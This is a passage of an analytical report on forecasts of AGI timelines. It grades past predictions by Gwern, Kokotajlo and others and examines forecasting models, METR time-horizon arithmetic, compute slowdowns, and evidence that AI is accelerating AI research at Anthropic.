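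He describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT with a more convenient web interface. OpenAI had made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Scale had made the underlying model possible, but the release of ChatGPT, which drew the most attention to language models, depended more on further training and ease of use than on another increase in size.

### Technical forecasts from 2022

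Gwern did better on technical questions. He expected more "striking" gains from inner monologue, his term for having a model reason step by step before it answers. He also suggested letting a model write hard problems for itself, answer each one many times and train on its most frequent answers. By 2025 he had added that the gains had still not ended. OpenAI's o1, which appeared four months after his two-year window closed, showed how much a model could gain from training to reason at length. Gwern, a strong believer in scaling, forecast this improvement correctly, but it came from RL and inference compute as well as from larger pretrained models.

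He also predicted that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token. Chinchilla had shown that PaLM was too large for the amount of text Google had trained it on. According to a leak reported by CNBC, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters, but Google trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as PaLM. Companies have kept the designs of many later models secret, so outsiders cannot rule out a larger dense model.

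Gwern argued that earlier systems had already shown that generating video took a lot of compute but was not especially hard. He expected that whoever solved it would probably keep the model's weights private. In February 2024, OpenAI demonstrated Sora, which generated video clips of up to a minute from written descriptions, and did not release its weights. Gwern set no standard of quality, but a careful reader in 2022 would probably have accepted this as a success.

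He was more tentative about mathematics, offering it as one possible surprise. He thought automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement, citing language models that could code, step-by-step reasoning, tree search and more compute. Models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, more than a year after his two-year window. The factors he named proved important, but most of them were methods, so scale explains only part of the progress.

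Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, such as a picture that a classifier mislabels after a few pixels are changed. Gwern expected the largest vision models to become robust to them without any special technique. In 2025 he noted that this was "not yet proven" and that researchers had abandoned the line of work, partly because they had turned to smaller models. His prediction that continual learning would emerge naturally also remains unproven, because developers have not used the method he had in mind.

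Gwern also expected no major progress in self-driving, because he doubted that cars could run the largest models. By the end of 2023, however, Waymo was charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco. Gwern could defend his reasoning about the models by replying that this came from years of specialised engineering and had little to do with large general models, but that would not defend his forecast about self-driving.

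At the end of the follow-up, he predicted that most of the things his readers were imagining would happen within 10 to 20 years, but warned that most would not happen within two, often for no good reason. A project might fail because an important employee left, a company's lawyers delayed it or nobody bothered to finish it.

### Kokotajlo's scenario

Kokotajlo tried to write the most realistic history he could, with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the first three years.

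| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The published totals are eight claims partly right and six wrong, but the yearly figures add up to nine and seven. Claims about later years were less accurate. Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were fully right, compared with seven of the 16 about 2024.

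The grader scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant the fact was already generally known and 5 meant no existing trend pointed to it. Two of the most impressive claims were that in 2023 revenue from AI models would be high enough to recoup their training costs within about a year, and that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reader pointed to Grok-2, trained in 2024 with an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as a close match for the second.

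The worst errors were about the AI industry. Kokotajlo expected the hype to fade in 2024 because chatbots would already have won most of their potential users, and he expected new factories to ease the chip shortage. The grader found that technical claims were generally more accurate than claims about society, and that the scenario tended to underestimate AI's capabilities.

In the scenario's version of 2024, developers build systems in which a model writes notes to itself and uses them in its next steps. Even after fine-tuning, these systems work much less well than the developers had hoped, because the model gets distracted and eventually produces gibberish. In September 2024, o1 showed that RL could make long written reasoning work. Kokotajlo had foreseen the right method but underestimated it, because it still needed a way to train models to use it.

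The grades are fairly subjective. The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on the grader's intuition, with a few quick searches. Some entries were hardly forecasts. For example, "The hype is building", from the 2022 section, became a prediction that hype would build that year. The published average for correctness is 1.43 out of 2, although the yearly figures imply 1.34. The evaluation compares this with an average of 0.82 for Isaac Asimov in an earlier study, but calls the comparison unfair because Asimov was typically predicting 36 years ahead.

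### The sceptic's forecast

Nostalgebraist expected progress to continue. He thought larger language models would be highly useful and would probably automate every routine language task one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3. But he did not think they would be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. He expected them to produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning more often than GPT-3 did, but predicted that "little will come of it".

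He argued that training rewards a model for reducing its worst errors everywhere at once, so a small model becomes mediocre at almost everything and a larger one makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. After reading tens of thousands of samples from his own chatbot, he could not name any new ability it had gained when he moved it from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 6.1 billion.

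His forecast about abstract reasoning was wrong about the systems that followed. They did well on Olympiad problems and FrontierMath, where answers are either right or wrong, so imitating how reasoning sounds would not have been enough. The forecast is harder to grade as a claim about scale, because he was writing about larger language models, and the systems that did so well in mathematics also had RL and much more time to work on each problem. Pretraining alone might have stalled where he expected, in which case he was right about scale, but his essay would still have misled anyone who used it to predict what AI would do.

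Within months, new evidence cast doubt on one part of his argument. He had written that it was very hard to find any ability that appeared suddenly with scale, apart from GPT-3's arithmetic. In November 2021 he added that preliminary results from BIG-Bench included two tasks with sudden improvements at around 100 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that some jumps of this kind depend on how researchers score the task, so his original view that abilities improve gradually may have been partly right.

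His forecast for GPT-4 used the example of a Harry Potter plot summary by GPT-3 in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in hospital. He wrote that GPT-4 would make this kind of mistake a little less often, but would still make it. This was almost certain to come true, because only a model that never made such mistakes could refute it. A believer's forecast that a larger model will do something surprising is similarly easy to confirm, since one impressive result is enough.

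### How much the record proves

Vague forecasts are a problem on both sides. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the claim that a model's error falls as a power law of compute from the claim that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that evidence could refute the first claim but not the second, because the second doesn't say exactly which abilities will appear or when. Gwern's 2022 list includes an extreme example of vagueness, the prediction of at least one development that nobody expected, which would probably come true in almost any two-year period in AI. He later counted ChatGPT as that development.

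The most informative forecasts were those that could easily have been wrong. Finnveden's curve was one, since PaLM's average could have fallen well above or below it. PaLM is also the cleanest test of whether scale caused the improvement, because Google published its results before developers began to rely on RL for reasoning. From late 2024 on, larger pretraining runs, RL and inference compute all contributed to the best systems. A forecast that AI would be good at mathematics by 2025 was right, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from scale.

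Selection makes the record look better than it was. Thousands of people discussed GPT-3 online, and readers now return to the ones who were right and easily forget the failures. If 500 people each make a bold prediction with a 2% chance of being right, about ten will be right by luck. One reader of Hippke's post predicted that Nvidia, Amazon, Google or another large company would release a language model with more than a trillion parameters and sell access to it before the end of 2020, but none did. The reader had declined to bet at even odds that a company other than OpenAI would build the next such model, saying that betting money made them nervous.

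Lesser-known forecasters who check their own predictions have had more mixed results. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* gives a C− to the prediction that, by the end of 2023, several people would have well-paid programming jobs and publicly admit that AI did all their coding. Such cases became less unusual, but a few years later than predicted.

Surveys reduce the selection problem because researchers choose the participants before anyone knows who will be right. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, concludes that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023, which supports the believers' complaint that the field was too cautious. But surveys can also mislead. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 experts and finds that only one outcome fell outside their 90% confidence intervals. They had expected AI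 to beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. The writer found this record astonishingly good, but a second survey in 2022 cast doubt on how much the experts really knew.

Gwern, Jones, Finnveden and Kokotajlo all thought that models would keep improving as they got larger and that companies could afford to build them, and they were right about both. Someone who trusted their forecasts in 2021 would have been much better prepared for the next three years than someone who expected language models to remain a curiosity. The forecasts were less reliable on timing and on how companies and the public would react.

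Their record is weaker evidence about AGI, because nearly all the successful forecasts covered no more than the next three years, and most concerned tasks that existing models could already do, though badly. Forecasting AGI means looking further ahead, to abilities such as learning a job over several months. Gwern's forecast about continual learning is among those that have not yet come true.

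## Which of the beliefs short timelines depend on

People who expect AGI soon often hold all six beliefs, but a forecast of AGI within ten years may not need all six to be true. Supposing that one belief is false while keeping the other five shows how much the case for the forecast depends on it.

### Removing one belief at a time

If the bitter lesson is wrong, hand-built knowledge will keep giving AI systems an advantage. Developers could still reach AGI with systems that combine such knowledge with learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold to solve protein structure prediction. The forecast would be in doubt only if each occupation needed its own hand-built system, because there are hundreds of occupations and few engineers know them well.

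Short timelines depend even less on the belief that links prediction to understanding. AGI is defined by the work a system can do, so a system that did most cognitive jobs as well as people would qualify even if nobody thought it understood anything. The belief does give a reason to expect skills to carry over to untested tasks, and someone who drops it has to show directly that they do.

Short timelines depend much more on the belief that performance improves with compute. If extra compute didn't improve performance, better algorithms would help less too, because much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress consists of getting the same result with less compute. Using the saved compute for more training would bring no improvement, so progress would have to come from new kinds of training. The forecast therefore needs the continuation claim in some form, though it doesn't need an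 exact power law. Improvement could be irregular or slow down somewhat and still be fast enough.

If current methods cannot supply the missing abilities, AGI can arrive within ten years only if someone finds the missing idea in time. That is possible, and Sutskever's guess of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person allows for it. Short timelines therefore require only that researchers will find and scale up any missing idea within about ten years, which is a weaker claim than the sufficiency claim.

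The belief about benchmarks could be wrong in several ways. If models were no more capable than in 2023, the argument for short timelines would fail, but that is hard to believe when customers are paying to use them. If benchmarks exaggerate ability by a constant factor, the forecast date for AGI becomes a year or two later. The argument is harder to assess if models are improving quickly at work that a program can check and hardly at all at other work, because forecasters would then have no trend to extend for much of what AGI requires. The argument could be made without benchmarks, but it would still require some evidence that connects measured performance to real work.

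Forecasts of AGI at later dates depend more on the belief that compute and investment will keep growing. Companies have already paid for or signed contracts for much of the growth to the end of 2028, so a forecast of AGI in 2028 barely depends on this belief. A forecast for 2034 depends on it much more, unless better ideas make up for the lack of hardware.

### People who accept some of the beliefs

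Sutton shows that someone can accept the bitter lesson and still reject language models. His colleague Javed thinks a different method could produce a very capable learning agent in five to ten years, so the disagreement is mainly about which method to use.

Short timelines neither follow from the argument from prediction nor depend on it. Nostalgebraist accepted the argument in 2021 but still expected future language models to be "highly impactful, but banal", and thought they might one day become parts of an AGI. Amodei hardly mentioned the argument when he gave Patel his forecast, yet he called it "crazy" to say that his "country of geniuses" won't exist by 2035.

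Ege Erdil is a more useful comparison because he accepts much of this worldview. He worked at Epoch AI, helped correct the constants in Chinchilla's formula, and co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. He expects scaling to continue and AI to eventually cause explosive economic growth. But in an April 2025 interview with Patel, he estimated that AI would be able to fully replace remote workers around 2045. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner.

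Over the previous decade, enormous increases in compute brought a handful of major abilities, including playing games, using language and reasoning about mathematics. Erdil thinks that full automation needs several more abilities as major as these, such as working coherently for months. Compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate for much longer, so he expects the later ones to take longer to arrive. He also doubts that AI researchers could compensate for the slower growth, because they would still need compute for their experiments.

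He made this forecast before the progress of 2026, and some of the abilities he had in mind have improved faster than it implied. But his reasoning shows that someone can believe in scaling, accept that benchmark gains are partly real, and still forecast a date twenty years away.

### Biological anchors

Forecasters who build models have to write down their assumptions, which makes it easier to see what their forecasts depend on. The best-known early model is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

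Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Her lowest anchor was the computation a person's brain does in the first thirty years of life, roughly 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs about 10¹⁵ a second. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computation nervous systems did during evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for which she used scaling laws to work out how much data a network of roughly the brain's capacity would need.

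She then estimated how quickly algorithms would improve and computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend. She combined these estimates to get, for each year, the probability that someone could afford the training run. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The model depends on growth in compute and on the assumption that enough compute, with ordinary improvements in algorithms, would produce transformative AI. It has no input for whether prediction requires understanding. The doubtful step is the inference from matching the brain's computation to being able to do human work. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 was not transformative AI. That counts against the lifetime anchor, which is the lowest, but the others are so much higher that they remain untested.

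### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, has a newer model built around the automation of AI research. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

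The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The main inputs are the growth of compute and research labour, the effect of both on algorithms, and an estimate of how far current systems are from that milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to make that last estimate, using METR's time horizons, the companies' revenue, or coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers.

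They prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so a simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he regarded as roughly a lower bound, it would take almost nine doublings and the date would be spring 2030.

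The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. But much of the evidence on uplift comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. Lifland and his co-authors also list large weaknesses in the time-horizon method. They don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does.

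Their dates have moved a long way in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding fully automated and superintelligence reached in 2027, in the *AI 2027* scenario |
| January 2026 | Autonomous coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
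| November 2026 | An AI researcher better than the best people, probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

The January figures come from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which cites The Guardian, and the April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The ranges around the August medians are wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

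Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, though they considered that a worse indicator. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August they had raised their estimate to between 70 and 90%. This is a fairly good record for a detailed scenario, but it covers the easier predictions, and nobody can yet grade the ones about what happens once AI does most of the research.

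### The arithmetic of time horizons

The simplest method is to extend METR's trend. If the horizon is now *h*, the required horizon is *H*, and it doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. If AGI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the horizon has to grow 125-fold from 16 hours, which is almost exactly seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would take 28 months, until September 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, and 49 months, until June 2030, if it doubles every seven.

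The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rows for higher success rates use METR's curve with a slope of 1, which makes the 80% horizon 1/4 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon 1/99 of it.

| Assumption | Doublings | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours to 2,000 hours, 50% success | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| Start at 40 hours | 5.6 | 23 | 40 |
| Start at 1.6 hours | 10.3 | 41 | 72 |
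| Require 167 hours (a month of work) | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Require 10,000 hours (five years of work) | 9.3 | 37 | 65 |
| Require 80% success | 9.0 | 36 | 63 |
| Require 99% success | 13.6 | 54 | 95 |

Requiring 99% success delays the date most, by 26 months at the faster rate. A slower doubling time comes next, adding 21 months in the basic example, and it also lengthens the delay from every other change. Mistakes about the starting point or the required length matter less. Starting at 1.6 hours, on the assumption that METR's tasks overstate ability on real work tenfold, adds only 13 months.

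The AI Futures Project changed two of these assumptions in April. It shortened its doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and it lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. For a target seven doublings away, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the target forward by more than ten months. Cutting the required horizon to a third brings it forward by about six months.

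Even the slowest case in the table takes less than eight years. For the basic example to take more than ten years, the doubling time would have to average more than 17 months, or about 9 months with 99% success. It is therefore hard to use this arithmetic to put AGI more than ten years away.

The forecast is weakest in assuming that the trend will continue for seven or more doublings and that a system with a 2,000-hour horizon would be an AGI. METR measured the trend mostly on software tasks, and horizons in other kinds of work may be far shorter. A system could also finish a year-long programming project and still be unable to learn a client's preferences over that year. If AGI requires an ability that doesn't develop as horizons lengthen, the trend could continue indefinitely without producing AGI.

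### What a compute slowdown does to the dates

A straight extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep growing as fast. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill and co-authors model what happens if compute growth slows. In their model, time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in time horizons should be proportional to growth in compute.

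Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they find that an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than it would under simple extrapolation. This delay is far longer than most of the changes in the table produce.

A rough calculation shows why the delay can be so large. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while compute grows fivefold each year, and that the two doubling rates stay proportional. If compute growth then slows to one doubling a year, the horizon takes about 9.3 months to double. If the slowdown begins after two more years of fast growth, the horizon will already have doubled six times. The basic example then needs only one more doubling, so it takes 33 months instead of 28. With 99% success required, more than seven doublings remain, and the total rises from 54 months to 95.

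A slowdown therefore matters little to someone who expects AGI in 2028 but a great deal to someone who expects it in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project accounts for a similar effect. In a reply to a reader, it explains that its forecasts have a longer tail towards later dates than towards earlier ones, partly because it expects compute and human research labour to grow more slowly in later years.

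Whitfill and his co-authors assume that AI cannot speed up software research enough to make progress take off without more compute. This assumption largely determines how serious the slowdown is, and recent evidence casts some doubt on it.

### Automated AI research

Scaling doesn't have to produce AGI directly if it can produce systems that are good at AI research. Those systems could look for the missing ideas themselves or help people find them sooner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds this expectation among people who think that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. Those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence largely agree about the speed of progress.

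Someone who takes this route can reject the sufficiency claim and still expect short timelines. They must instead believe that current methods are sufficient for AI research, or at least for enough of it to matter.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with longer timelines should revise their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, though Anthropic's figure may not measure quite the same thing.

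OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman has said the company may fail completely to reach it.

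### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

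METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That fits poorly with a model in which capability grows in proportion to compute. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

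Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would mean for Anthropic's researchers. She now works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her argument goes as follows:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. Doubling the total to four while compute still contributes one means that software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast.
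2. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the required speed-up keeps rising. Cotra puts it at perhaps ten times by now, with a lot of uncertainty.

That is close to the twelvefold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, though the match may be a coincidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

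If a better model speeds up research, the next one arrives sooner and speeds it up further. Cotra concludes that simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reached a similar view within days of METR's report. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a higher bar than AGI as defined here, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

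They tried several methods. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. But most of these methods start from METR's report or from Anthropic's figures about itself, so if those sources are misleading, most of the estimates will be wrong at once.

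Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They treat this mainly as a failure of the model. Such a large surprise is also a reason to examine the evidence closely, but outsiders can't do so properly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

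The evidence METR could publish leaves a lot of room for doubt. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. Infobae notes that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. The acceleration is also clearest in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi acknowledges that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend.

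### Whether AI can find what it lacks

Naam found that AI's time horizon on the real tasks of OpenAI's researchers was short and grew slowly from June to October. This directly challenges the idea that AI is about to automate AI research. If AI were taking over research, one would expect faster improvement on those tasks.

Both findings could be right, because METR studied Anthropic while Naam used data from OpenAI and Google. An assistant can also greatly speed up a researcher by doing hundreds of short tasks well, even if it cannot manage a long one. Anthropic currently works roughly this way. Its staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, though METR saw signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI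 can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

A deeper objection is that current systems may be unable to invent what they lack. AI has improved fastest at writing code and running experiments, where a program can check the result. Finding a new principle of learning also takes judgement about which problems are worth pursuing, often months before there is anything to measure. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR suggests that this judgement is still weak. If this judgement depends on learning from long experience, AI might need that missing ability in order to discover how to create it.

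But people can supply the judgement as long as they remain part of the process. A researcher who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take will find a good idea sooner, even if the AI never has one. The objection is therefore much stronger against fully automated research than against research that AI accelerates.

Compute for experiments limits both. Cotra's calculation assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so a tenfold increase in labour makes software research about 3.2 times as fast. If labour accounted for only a quarter of the result, the same increase would make it 1.8 times as fast. METR said it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Testing whether a system improves over six months of working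 with the same people takes a good part of six months.

In a related assessment published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't think they had. In its prospectus, which Cotra quotes, the company said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as AI doubling the pace of progress. This is strong evidence that AI now contributes a good deal to AI research, but it doesn't settle whether AI will also contribute the kind of ideas that Sutskever thinks are missing.

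### A later forecast from a broader group

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the results of April and May 2026 surveys of a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

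Part of the difference from the AI Futures forecasts comes from how AGI is defined. The institute's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI lags can delay the date by years. This report's definition requires only that AGI match people at most economically valuable cognitive work. The institute's question is also about when experts will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does.

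The definition can't explain everything, because Lifland and colleagues think AI able to automate all white-collar work could well arrive before 2028, and such AI would come close to meeting the institute's standard. The panel answered about six months before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the panel was asked about every occupation, so it had good reason to give weight to tasks that nobody can score, which benchmarks leave out.
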